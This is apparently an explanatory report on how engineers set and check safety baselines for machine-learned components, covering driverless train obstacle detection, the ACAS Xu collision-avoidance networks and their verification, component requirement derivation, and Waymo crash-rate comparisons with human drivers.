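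Lahneche and colleagues conclude that expectations of driverless trains should be reasonable, since people cannot avoid every collision either. But they also want detection at longer range than today's, and at least as good as a driver's, because braking late still reduces the speed of impact. In the 160 km/h example, the driver who reacts at 588 m hits the obstacle at about 102 km/h. A detector that reacts at 800 m without delay hits it at about 70 km/h, with less than half the energy. Both speeds would probably kill a person on the track, but if the obstacle is a lorry, the lower speed reduces the risk to passengers from derailment. Counting collisions treats these outcomes as the same, so the developer should also compare detection distance and speed at impact. A sensor that sees beyond 988 m could allow the train to stop before the obstacle, which is impossible for a driver who can see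 only 800 m.

### The driver's other duties

The driver's other work has no such easy baseline. According to the ATO-Sense research that Tagiew and Balaji cite, about 69 per cent of a train driver's tasks involve visual perception, so almost a third do not. Drivers talk to dispatchers, check the timetable, watch for faults on the displays and notice when the train sounds or feels wrong. After a collision they stop other trains by radio, report what happened and look after the passengers until help arrives.

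Even when watching the track, a driver has to judge what people will do next as well as detect them. A track worker who has stepped back and raised a hand in answer to the horn needs a different response from a child beside an open gate. *Beyond object identification* (2024) is about how drivers evaluate the risk of a collision. Rosić, Stamenkovic and colleagues, in *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles*, asked Serbian drivers which obstacles matter and how they react to them. The ATO-Sense drivers did not have to make these judgements, because the researchers told them to react to every cube, whether or not it looked dangerous.

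Tagiew (2023), in *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric*, proposes splitting perception at the front of the train into subfunctions and measuring each one separately, so that developers can compare machines with drivers and predict accidents in a given operating domain. He offers a preliminary measure for obstacle detection only. A developer can count how many cubes a driver saw, but would need a different kind of experiment to find out how often drivers correctly decide that a person beside the track is safe, or notice a strange vibration and stop before a wheel fails. Until someone runs those experiments, developers can support the claim that a driverless train is "at least as safe" with measurements for obstacle detection, but with little more than expert judgement for the other subfunctions.

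## When the replaced part is software: aircraft collision avoidance

Researchers can only sample how a train driver or a careful motorist behaves, but when a learned component replaces software, engineers can run the old software on any input and see exactly what it does. They have done this with systems that help aircraft avoid mid-air collisions.

An airborne collision avoidance system is a last resort for when air traffic control and the pilots have failed to keep two aircraft apart. It tracks nearby aircraft and, if one becomes a threat, tells the pilot how to avoid it. Large commercial aircraft worldwide must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The current generation, TCAS II, tells pilots to climb or descend. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), TCAS II often raises false alarms, which add to the pilots'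 workload.

The intended successor to TCAS II is a family of systems called ACAS X. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, gives vertical advice, as TCAS II does, while ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can also order turns. Engineers wrote the logic of TCAS II as a set of rules. For ACAS X, they built a mathematical model of how encounters unfold, with penalties for near collisions and smaller ones for needless alerts. A computer then calculated the best advice for each situation.

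### The risk ratio

Mid-air collisions are too rare for engineers to compare two systems by their accident records. They count near mid-air collisions instead, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They also use simulated flights. From recordings of real traffic, they build an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft approach one another. They draw a large number of encounters from it and simulate each one with and without the system. Then

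risk ratio = probability of a near mid-air collision with the system ÷ probability without it

Suppose a million simulated encounters lead to 2,000 near collisions with no system, 200 with the old system and 150 with the new one. The risk ratios are 0.10 and 0.075, so the new system removes a quarter of the risk that the old one left. The new system may have caused some of its 150 near collisions by sending an aircraft into the path of another that would have passed safely. Analysts count these separately because the overall ratio doesn't show how many there are.

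### From a table to a set of networks

ACAS Xu describes an encounter with seven numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the direction to it, its heading, the speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. For horizontal manoeuvres, its developers placed a grid of 120 million points over these values. At each point, a table stores scores for five options: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). In flight, the system finds the nearest grid point and picks the option with the best score.

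The table needs more than 2 GB of storage, even after the developers reduced it by a factor of 180. Older certified aircraft computers can't hold that much, and certifying new ones is expensive. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen therefore trained a 2.4 MB neural network to reproduce the table's scores (*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2018), so the table is both the training data and the safety baseline.

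The network chose the same option as the table at about 98 per cent of the grid points. A standard training method would have done worse because it treats all errors in the scores alike, and a tiny error can swap the best two options. With that method, the network reproduced the table's turns only 72 to 74 per cent of the time. Penalising errors that could change the choice raised this to 90–94 per cent.

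The single network took 50 times as long to run as the table, so the researchers replaced it with 45 small ones, each for a different combination of previous advice and time to loss of vertical separation. They then used the table and successive versions of these networks in simulations of 10 million encounters.

| Version | Near collisions per million encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversed turn |
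|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 147.2 | 67.1% | 2.7% |
| First networks | 184.6 | 56.7% | 4.8% |
| After removing a jump in the scores | 156.4 | 61.0% | 4.4% |
| After also training for in-flight adjustments | 145.1 | 65.1% | 3.1% |

The paper doesn't report how many near collisions would happen without any system, so it gives no risk ratios. But that number would be the same for the table and the networks, so it cancels out when we compare them. The first networks' risk ratio was 25 per cent higher than the table's, and the final networks' was about 1 per cent lower. If every encounter counted equally, the final networks had 21 fewer near collisions than the table in 10 million encounters. That difference is too small to show that they are safer, but the first networks' 374 extra near collisions are hard to attribute to chance.

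Both improvements came from learning how the networks differed from the table. The table contained an abrupt penalty for ending an alert while the aircraft were still on course to pass too close. Neural networks of this kind are continuous functions and fit sudden jumps badly, so the penalty also distorted scores elsewhere. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and applied it by formula afterwards.

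The other problem arose because ACAS Xu adjusts the table's scores in flight, for example to avoid ending a strong turn too early. Training had widened the gap between the networks' best and second-best scores, so the same adjustments changed fewer decisions than they did with the table. Comparing the networks with the unadjusted table would not have revealed this problem.

### Three meanings of "as safe as the table"

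"As safe as the table" could mean that a network gives the same advice as the table for every input, that it has the same safety properties, such as always ordering a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, or that it has the same risk ratio over the simulated encounters. The three invented networks below show that a network can be as safe as the table in one sense but not in another. The table in these examples always orders a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

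| Network's difference from the table | Same advice? | Has the property? | Same risk ratio? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns left instead of right when an intruder approaches exactly head-on | No | Yes | Yes, if both turns work equally well |
| Switches between left and right every second in head-on encounters | No | Yes | No, because the aircraft hardly leaves its path |
| Outputs "clear of conflict" for a head-on intruder at one combination of speeds that never occurs in the simulation | No | No | Yes |

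A network that gave the same advice as the table for every input would match it in all three senses, but it would also copy the table's mistakes. Julian and colleagues show a simulated encounter in which the network advised a turn seven seconds before the table did, and another in which it advised turning the opposite way. In both cases, the network prevented a near collision that the table did not.

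Average agreement can also be misleading, because most grid points call for no action. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the widely used public ACAS Xu networks with the tables. The networks agreed with at least 92 per cent of the "clear of conflict" entries but only 57 to 70 per cent of the entries that ordered a turn. The networks may have learned from a different version of the tables, which could explain some of the mismatch. Boniol and colleagues used five tables of about 90 million points each, whereas the 2018 table had 120 million in total. Even so, an authority should ask for a separate agreement figure for turns, because wrong answers there are the most dangerous.

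### What formal verification proved

Simulation can miss a dangerous input no matter how many encounters it covers. Formal verification can prove that a network never gives a certain output for any input in a range. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to 45 ACAS Xu networks. The program treats a network as a system of equations and searches for an input that violates a chosen property. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the range, including those between the grid points.

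The researchers tested ten properties. Two rule out "clear of conflict" in specified situations with an intruder directly ahead, and both held on all 42 networks tested. Another, which requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring option when the intruder is distant and much slower, failed on 35 networks. The researchers judged this acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. Some checks ran out of time. The networks and properties are still a standard test for verification software, including in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

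The table does not have all ten properties either. Boniol and colleagues found that four of them failed on at least two of the five tables. The comparison with the 2017 results is inexact because two of the four originally concerned scores, which Boniol and colleagues' compressed tables do not store, and Katz and colleagues had tested the other two on only one network each. Still, Boniol and colleagues reasonably ask whether the table or the expectations of aviation experts should define correct behaviour. A network that obeys a sensible rule the table breaks may be better than its baseline, even though the two are not equivalent.

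Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice, but avoiding a collision takes a series of them. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore included the aircraft's movement in the proof in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). They worked with two simplified open-source systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, and divided the possible encounters into small cells. For each cell, they found all the advice the network could give and calculated where the aircraft could be one second later. They repeated this until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. If that set contains no near collision, none can happen as long as the aircraft move as assumed.

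The networks matched their tables only 94.9 per cent of the time for VerticalCAS and 97.9 per cent for HorizontalCAS, yet both passed verification. However, the HorizontalCAS proof held only if the intruder flew straight and the other aircraft turned at exactly the expected rate. It failed under slightly looser assumptions. Retrained networks that gave more alerts tolerated turn-rate deviations of 0.2 degrees per second.

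With VerticalCAS, near collisions were possible when the pilot took three seconds to respond, because the system could keep reversing its advice while the pilot was still following an earlier instruction. Blocking a second reversal solved this.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from near collisions to see whether the early ACAS Xu networks could lead to them. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with advisories and an intruder flying straight at constant speed, and still found encounters that ended in a collision. This is strong evidence against the networks, but showing that they are worse than the table would require simulating the table in the same encounters.

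A failed proof also doesn't necessarily mean a high risk ratio. As *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) explains, this kind of analysis classes a system as unsafe even if the only route to a collision is a very unlikely series of manoeuvres. A risk ratio gives such a series very little weight. Some newer methods calculate probabilities instead, and *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) tests one of them on the ACAS Xu networks.

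### Falling back on the table

Engineers can keep the table's entries for the places where the network is known to be wrong. Christensen and colleagues at the aerospace centre DLR describe a design that Damour and colleagues published in 2021. It divides the possible encounters into boxes, and a verification tool checks whether the network's advice is consistent with the table throughout each box. If the tool cannot prove this, the system stores the table's entries for that box. In flight, the system checks the stored entries first and runs the network only if it finds no match. Damour and colleagues limited their proof to aircraft at fixed speeds that had already lost vertical separation.

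The DLR researchers built a simpler version for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They ran the networks at every grid point and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong. They trained and tested on the same data, which is acceptable here because the grid contains every case the network has to reproduce, so memorising is the aim. This would normally be a serious mistake, because a network can memorise its training examples and fail on new ones.

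The networks were right at 99.65 per cent of the HorizontalCAS points and 97.77 per cent of the VerticalCAS points. Including the stored corrections, HorizontalCAS took up about 5 MB and VerticalCAS about 234 MB. Corrections made up more than 99 per cent of the VerticalCAS total, so a small error rate can undo much of the compression.

The combined system matches the table at every grid point, but real encounters fall between the points. The DLR system rounds each encounter to the nearest point, whereas Damour and colleagues' proof covers every point inside a box. HorizontalCAS also fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. The DLR researchers estimate that each part of a full ACAS Xu system would have about 1.2 billion grid points, compared with 53,792 in their version.

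A learned component may not be necessary. Boniol and colleagues compressed each 944 MB table to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB using a binary decision diagram instead of a neural network. Such a diagram reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests and stores repeated patterns only once. Each compressed version gives exactly the same advice as the original table at every grid point.

The diagram keeps only the best option, not the scores. ACAS Xu needs the scores when several intruders are nearby, because it combines the scores for each one to find a manoeuvre that suits all the threats. The DLR networks also learn only the best option. A system with this limitation can match the table in every encounter with one intruder and still be unable to reproduce its behaviour with two.

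### European rules for learned components in aircraft

Aviation's numerical targets and its "equivalent level of safety" rule do not cover how to check a neural network, but a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does. In it, EASA asks developers, among other things, to estimate how much worse a network might perform on new inputs than on its test data. Christensen and colleagues argue that their design meets this objective without an estimate, because they have checked every grid point. This approach would not work for a camera-based obstacle detector, because nobody can list every possible image.

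EASA is still preparing its formal rules. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal on AI trustworthiness (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). EASA expects the rules to "maintain the current level of safety". This makes current safety the baseline for the regulation as a whole but sets no target for an individual network. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still described the latest version of its concept paper as "Proposed Issue 03".

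Industry is writing a companion standard for the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The two standards bodies behind it, EUROCAE and SAE International, set up a joint committee in 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. The target publication date was then June 2026, according to slides for SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development.

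### When the traffic changes

Engineers comparing a network with the table can query the table completely. Developers of driverless trains and cars lack such a reference, so they have to estimate how quickly a human driver reacts and argue about how careful that driver is. But a risk ratio also depends on the encounter model, and traffic may change after engineers build that model.

Suppose a network has 100 near collisions per million ordinary encounters and the table has 120. In slow overtaking encounters, the network has 400 per million and the table has 200. If overtaking makes up 5 per cent of encounters, the network does better overall, with 115 near collisions per million against 124. If new drone services raise that share to 20 per cent, the network does worse, with 160 against 136, although neither system has changed.

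A network that gives the same advice as the table for every input would avoid this problem, because its risk would equal the table's in any traffic. But the table might no longer be good enough. The table's developers calculated the scores using assumptions about how intruders manoeuvre and how aircraft respond to advice, and new kinds of aircraft may behave differently. Before relying on the old comparison, an authority would need to update the encounter model with recent traffic and rerun the simulations for both the table and the network.

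## From a system baseline to a requirement on one component

The ACAS Xu table and the networks that copy it do the same job, so engineers can compare them directly. But most baselines describe a whole system. A railway may know how many collisions its trains have per million hours, while the maker of an obstacle detector knows how many test images its network gets wrong. Engineers have to connect these figures before they can turn the baseline into a requirement on the detector.

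### From accidents to failures

The calculation starts with a hazard, such as a train approaching an obstacle that the detector has not reported. Engineers divide the hazard into scenarios, for example a car stranded on a level crossing in daylight, because a detector may handle one scenario well and another badly. For each scenario,

hazard rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

The demand rate is the number of times per hour that the train meets a situation in which it needs the detector. The probability of failure on demand is the share of those occasions on which the detector fails. Some hazards never lead to an accident, so the engineers then calculate

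deaths per hour = hazard rate × probability that all other barriers fail × average deaths per accident

A barrier is anything else that can prevent the accident, such as a crossing sensor that stops the train.

Suppose a train meets a stranded car once in 100,000 hours and the detector misses 2 per cent of such cars. The hazard rate is then 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the crossing sensor fails one time in ten and a collision kills 0.5 people on average, the expected death rate is 10⁻⁸ per hour. Engineers set a requirement by running this calculation backwards. If an authority accepted only half as many deaths in this scenario, the detector could miss at most 1 per cent of stranded cars.

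This applies to a function that acts only when something triggers it. Speed control runs continuously, so its dangerous failure rate is already the hazard rate.

### Two baselines for one detector

Suppose an obstacle that threatens a collision appears once in 100,000 train hours, a frequency chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose also that drivers avoid 12 per cent of collisions, the overall figure from the European accident records. A train with a driver then has

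10⁻⁵ × 0.88 = 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour

or 8.8 in a million hours. A driverless train could match this while hitting 88 per cent of the obstacles.

Starting instead from safety integrity levels changes the baseline by a factor of 880. A function at SIL 4, the strictest level, must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour). If every collision counts as a detector failure, the detector may fail for only one obstacle in 1,000.

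The size of the gap depends on how common obstacles are. If they appeared ten times as often, the comparison with the driver would still allow the train to hit 88 per cent of them, because both trains would face the same obstacles. SIL 4 would allow it to hit only one in 10,000. Railways rarely know how many obstacles their trains meet, which gives the comparison with the driver a practical advantage.

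Neither figure is a sound requirement for the detector, because both include collisions that no detector could prevent. Suppose that 80 of every 100 obstacles appear too close for any train to stop, and that the driver avoids 12 of the other 20 and hits 8.

| | All obstacles | Obstacles for which the train could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles per hour | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Share the driver hits | 88% | 40% |
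| Share SIL 4 allows | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Difference | 880 times | 80 times |

A train with a perfect detector would still have 8 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour, 800 times the SIL 4 rate. The railway would need fences or slower trains to get below that rate. Engineers can require SIL 4 of the detector only if they don't count the collisions that even a perfect detector couldn't prevent.

SIL 4 may also be stricter than the detector needs. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) cites a risk analysis that rated selected automated driving functions from SIL 1 up to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3. Building on that analysis, the safe.trAIn project considered a 1 per cent probability of failure on demand appropriate. SIL 3 allows up to 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which in the example is 5 per cent of the avoidable obstacles and only eight times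 stricter than the driver's record.

Analysts also disagree about the driver. According to Thomas and Conrad, a simple assumption of 10⁻³ human errors per hour leads to demanding targets for the detector, while the accident records suggest lenient ones. They conclude that analysts should reconsider using the driver as a reference. Part of the problem is that analysts can learn little about obstacle detection from an hourly error rate unless they know how many obstacles the driver met in that hour.

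The driver's record on avoidable obstacles is a reasonable minimum, because a detector that does worse makes the train more dangerous unless something else improves. It is a poor final target, though, because an authority would find it hard to defend a detector that fails for 40 per cent of the people a train could have stopped for. The stricter limit should depend on how severe the accident could be, as it does in the railway Regulation's design targets.

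### From one obstacle to one image

A camera takes many images of each obstacle, so a limit on missed obstacles must still be converted into a limit on misread images. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows this conversion for an aircraft emergency braking system. As the aircraft taxis, a neural network searches each image from a forward-facing camera for the "No Entry" signs that mark restricted areas. If the system confirms a sign, it alerts the crew. It can also brake by itself, but Pai analyses only the alert.

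1. **Set the system's target.** The pilots should see the sign anyway, so a faulty alert counts as a minor failure. Aviation guidance allows 10⁻³ minor failures per flight hour.
2. **Divide it among the parts.** A fault tree, which is a diagram of how failures combine, gives the sign detector 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight.
3. **Convert it to one sign.** An aircraft meets two signs on an average flight, so Pai halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴. That is one missed sign in 5,000.
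4. **Count the images.** The system must detect a sign within 85 m while taxiing at up to 30 knots. A pilot who takes 3 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 66 m. The remaining 19 m last about 1.2 seconds, and the system has 12 images to work with.
5. **Choose a rule for confirming a sign.** The system confirms it if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so 7 misses are enough to lose it.
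6. **Solve for one image.** If the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, then

probability of losing the sign = sum over k = 7 to 12 of C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ

Here C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The result equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai rounds this down and requires the network to miss at most 10 per cent of images, which would lose about one sign in 20,000.

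A network that is wrong about one image in ten would therefore meet a target of one missed sign in 5,000 if the images were independent. They aren't, because all 12 show the same sign in the same light within about a second, so whatever hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the next.

Pai acknowledges this. He assumes independence only to write the requirements, and he wants testers to check the finished component on real, correlated sequences. But he also argues that the requirements meet the safety target "by construction", which is not true of the limit on single images. Suppose a network recognises 999 signs in every image but misses a faded one in all 12 of its images. It misses 0.1 per cent of images, a hundredth of the limit, but it loses one sign in 1,000, five times the allowance.

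Pai's separate requirement on whole signs would catch this network, as long as testers use complete approaches to many different signs. He calculates that checking the single-image rate would take about 26,400 independent images, and neighbouring frames do not count as independent.

The mix of images also matters, as the mix of encounters does for ACAS Xu. Pai defines a network's failure probability by weighting each error by how often that input occurs in service, so a network that meets the limit at one airport could exceed it at a foggier one. Pai reports that Dong, Zhao and others have applied the same idea to trained networks, estimating a network's probability of failure on demand from the pattern of inputs it will receive. Their method can show whether a particular network meets a requirement, but not what the requirement should be.

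Pai's calculation also leaves out false alarms, which he says makes the requirements too optimistic. Confirming a sign after five detections instead of six would relax the limit on missed images from about 12 per cent to almost 18, but it would also make the system more likely to confirm a sign that isn't there.

### Adding more channels

If one network is not reliable enough, engineers can use several detectors in parallel. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) do this for driverless freight trains running at up to 120 km/h. They set a limit of 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour, which corresponds to SIL 3, reasoning that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. They conclude from published performance data that a single machine-learning detector cannot meet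 this limit.

The basic module has two channels. One uses a neural network, and the other preferably uses conventional image processing. A voter reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does, and uses the shorter distance if they disagree about how far away it is. If the disagreement lasts, the voter reports a fault. Three of these modules feed a second voter, which accepts "no obstacle" only if all three agree. If all the voters work properly, the train fails to detect an obstacle only when all six channels miss it.

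Gleirscher and colleagues calculate the overall rate with a Markov model, which describes how the system moves between working and failed states. They find that the design can stay below 10⁻⁷ per hour using cameras alone, and they consider it "already certifiable today" under their assumptions.

One input to that calculation is how often the neural network misses an obstacle. Counting errors in a random sample would take too many images if errors are rare, so the researchers propose a method based on the coupon collector's problem, the problem of working out how many coupons a person must draw to complete a set. They first analyse the network mathematically and sort the images it classes as obstacles into connected groups. Testers then draw random obstacle images from a database until every group has at least one. If a substantial number of images fit no group, the developers retrain the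 network and start again. The method needs a large database of independent samples, and it can only reveal kinds of obstacle the database contains.

The other main assumption is that the channels fail independently. Different software helps, but fog, glare and darkness affect all cameras looking at the same scene. Suppose 90 per cent of obstacles are easy to see and each channel misses 0.1 per cent of them. The other 10 per cent are hard to see, and each channel misses 10 per cent of those. Within each group, the channels fail independently.

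| Channels that must all miss | Calculated from the average miss rate | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.012% | 0.10% |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁷ |

The simple calculation underestimates the miss rate by a factor of eight with two channels and about 60,000 with six. This happens because the same scenes are difficult for every channel, even though the channels in this example have no common fault. If one obstacle in 1,000 were invisible to every camera, adding channels could never bring the miss rate below one in 1,000.

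Gleirscher and colleagues recognise that the result depends on the channels being independent, and propose a statistical test for this. Such a test needs plenty of difficult scenes, because two good channels will look independent on easy ones. No outside team appears to have published a check of the assumption for this design. The researchers also suggest adding radar and laser sensors, which would probably increase independence more than a second or third camera because they do not depend on daylight.

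*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), a longer report from the same group, limits the claim to freight trains and metros. According to the report, a convincing safety case for driverless high-speed passenger trains is infeasible today because existing obstacle detection is reliable enough only up to 120 km/h. Even for slower trains, the safe.trAIn detector's poor test results are a reason to be cautious about calling the technology certifiable.

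### Counting distance instead of misses

All these calculations treat an obstacle as either detected or missed. On a railway, the distance at which the train detects it matters too. Tagiew illustrates this with a train that approaches a stranded car at 130 km/h and brakes at 1 m/s². The train sounds its horn and starts braking at the same moment, and the people in the car can hear the horn from at most 350 m away. The figures below follow from his assumptions.

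| Distance at detection | Time to escape after hearing the horn | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 6 s | 108 km/h |
| 350 m | 12 s | 88 km/h |
| 500 m | 14 s | 63 km/h |
| More than 652 m | Not needed | No collision |

A simple miss rate gives the same score to detection at 200 m and at 500 m, although the people in the car have more than twice as long to get out after detection at 500 m.

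The usual scores for image recognition do not help either. One measures how well the box the network draws around an object overlaps the correct box. An error in distance may barely show in the flat image, but on a curve it can determine whether the object appears to be on the track or beside it. Another score averages results over separate images, whereas a train's camera records a sequence of images as the train approaches an object.

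Tagiew therefore proposes plotting the distance by which a system has detected a chosen percentage of obstacles, such as 95 per cent, against the number of false alarms it raises per hour. Making a detector more sensitive usually increases both, so each system appears as a curve, and a buyer can compare systems at the same false alarm rate.

The horn and the brakes have separate limits on false alarms. For emergency braking, Tagiew adopts an earlier German project's limit of one false alarm in 10,000 hours, because a needless stop blocks the line and can damage the train. He suggests one in 100 hours for the horn, because sounding it needlessly mostly just annoys the neighbours. The required distances also differ. Sounding the horn from more than 350 m away doesn't help the people in the stranded car, while the train needs 652 m to brake in time to prevent the collision.

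The braking limit is very strict when applied to a single image. A system that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour, so one false stop in 10,000 hours is one in 360 million images. A network that wrongly reported an obstacle in one image out of 10,000 would do so more than three times an hour, so the system would need other evidence before it braked. In the six-channel design, if any one channel can stop the train and the channels' false alarms don't coincide, each channel may raise only one false alarm in 60,000 hours.

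Engineers can use this measure in place of the single probability of failure on demand in the hazard formula. They estimate how often the system detects an obstacle at each distance, multiply by the harm expected from detection at that distance, and add up the results. This takes more data than estimating a miss rate, but it gives the developer credit when the system detects an obstacle earlier, even if the train still cannot stop in time.

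### Barriers that need a driver

The hazard formula also credits barriers outside the component, and railways designed many of these for trains with a driver. Europe's Rail's *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2025) reviews these barriers for driverless trains. It covers the software that drives the train and reacts to incidents. It sets no target for the obstacle detector because a separate team handles perception, but the same method would apply.

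The engineers first ask what a failure of each function could cause, assuming that nothing else prevents the accident. They start from the Regulation's design targets of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ failures per hour for potentially fatal failures, and add a limit of 10⁻⁶ for failures that could injure people but not kill them. They then look for independent barriers and relax the limit accordingly. A barrier can be technical, such as the train protection system that brakes a speeding train whatever the driving software does, or human, such as an attendant who checks that a train is empty before it leaves service. It can also be a physical condition, since a train with its brakes off rolls away only on a slope.

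In an invented example, a function has a limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, and the driver notices nine out of ten failures in time. With the driver there, the limit can relax to 10⁻⁶, which is SIL 1 in the Europe's Rail scheme. Without the driver, it returns to 10⁻⁷, which is SIL 2. The railway then needs equipment that meets the stricter limit, even though the function hasn't changed, as well as a detector to watch the track.

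The passenger alarm is a real case. Under the current European rules, pulling the alarm alerts the driver, and the train brakes after 10 seconds if the driver does not respond. The driver can override the braking, for example to get out of a tunnel. Europe's Rail notes that this safeguard depends on a driver or attendant always being in the cab. A driverless train could send the alarm to a control centre, but it may have no connection on some parts of the line. If the train braked whenever nobody answered, it could stop in a tunnel while on fire.

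The analysis lists the alarm rule as an open question, but its final table allows 10⁻⁵ failures per hour for the software that monitors the alarm, a requirement below SIL 1. If that figure includes credit for the old barrier, it is too lenient for a train without staff in the cab.

Fire raises a similar problem. One proposed barrier relies on passengers noticing the fire and triggering a stop at a safe place. The engineers could count this barrier only by treating the passengers' response as an intuitive task with clear rules and good training, but passengers get no training. They suggest clear pictograms and safety cards like those on aircraft. The train must also keep running until it reaches the safe place, which depends on the traction control software. The designers planned to build all the driving software below SIL 1, and the safety engineers could not confirm that this was good enough.

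Barriers can also depend on the learned component. The analysis of horn failures describes prompt braking after the perception system detects an obstacle as one way to avoid hitting a track worker. If the perception team also counted the horn as a barrier against late braking, each team could relax its own requirement by relying on the other. Europe's Rail calls for the two analyses to be cross-checked. The check matters most when the perception system never detects the worker, because the train will then neither brake nor sound the horn.

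## Comparing crash rates like with like

Operators of driverless taxis already have accidents to count, whereas a developer of driverless trains has to estimate from a detector's miss rate how many accidents it would cause. Waymo says its cars had driven more than 270 million miles in five American cities with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Comparing their crash rate with that of human drivers requires crash and mileage totals for both groups, and the hard part is making sure that the two sets of figures measure the same thing.

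### Building a human crash rate

Researchers usually take human crashes from state databases of police reports and human mileage from government traffic estimates, as Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Benchmarks for retrospective automated driving system crash rate analysis*, did for several areas with driverless cars. The rate is

crashed vehicles per million miles = vehicles involved in crashes ÷ millions of miles driven

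The numerator of the human crash rate has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a driverless fleet's record counts each of its vehicles that crashes. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A driverless car that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same record as each of those drivers, but it looks twice as dangerous if a researcher compares it with one crash in 200 miles.

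The error is easy to make with published totals. In 2022, American police recorded 5.93 million crashes involving 10.53 million vehicles. Vehicles traveled 3.2 trillion miles that year, so there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

### The IIHS study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published an outside comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), in July 2026. It started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with the regulator NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates. For example, Cruise, which ran driverless taxis until October 2023, and its owner, General Motors, both reported each of Cruise's crashes.

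Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers excluded 239 that were not crashes or that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, and two more whose descriptions were too incomplete to judge, leaving 736.

Three researchers read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors or a well-known company's name. At least two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered "yes" for 80 incidents and "maybe" for 79, and counted both groups as reportable, which came to 22 per cent of all the incidents. Waymo had 89 of these 159 crashes, Cruise 50, the robotaxi company Zoox 10 and other companies 10.

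Only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a rate. The car had no human driver in 64 of Waymo's 89 crashes. Waymo's cars drove 49.96 million miles in that mode, so they had 1.28 crashes per million miles. In the same four urban areas, 901,525 human-driven vehicles were in police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Waymo's rate compared with people's |
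|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result deserves almost no weight, because it comes from two crashes in about half a million miles. The totals also mix the cities in different proportions, but this hardly affects the comparison. Los Angeles supplied 41 per cent of the human miles but only 10 per cent of Waymo's. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there lowers the overall human rate from 4.06 to 3.84, and Waymo's rate is 67 per cent below that.

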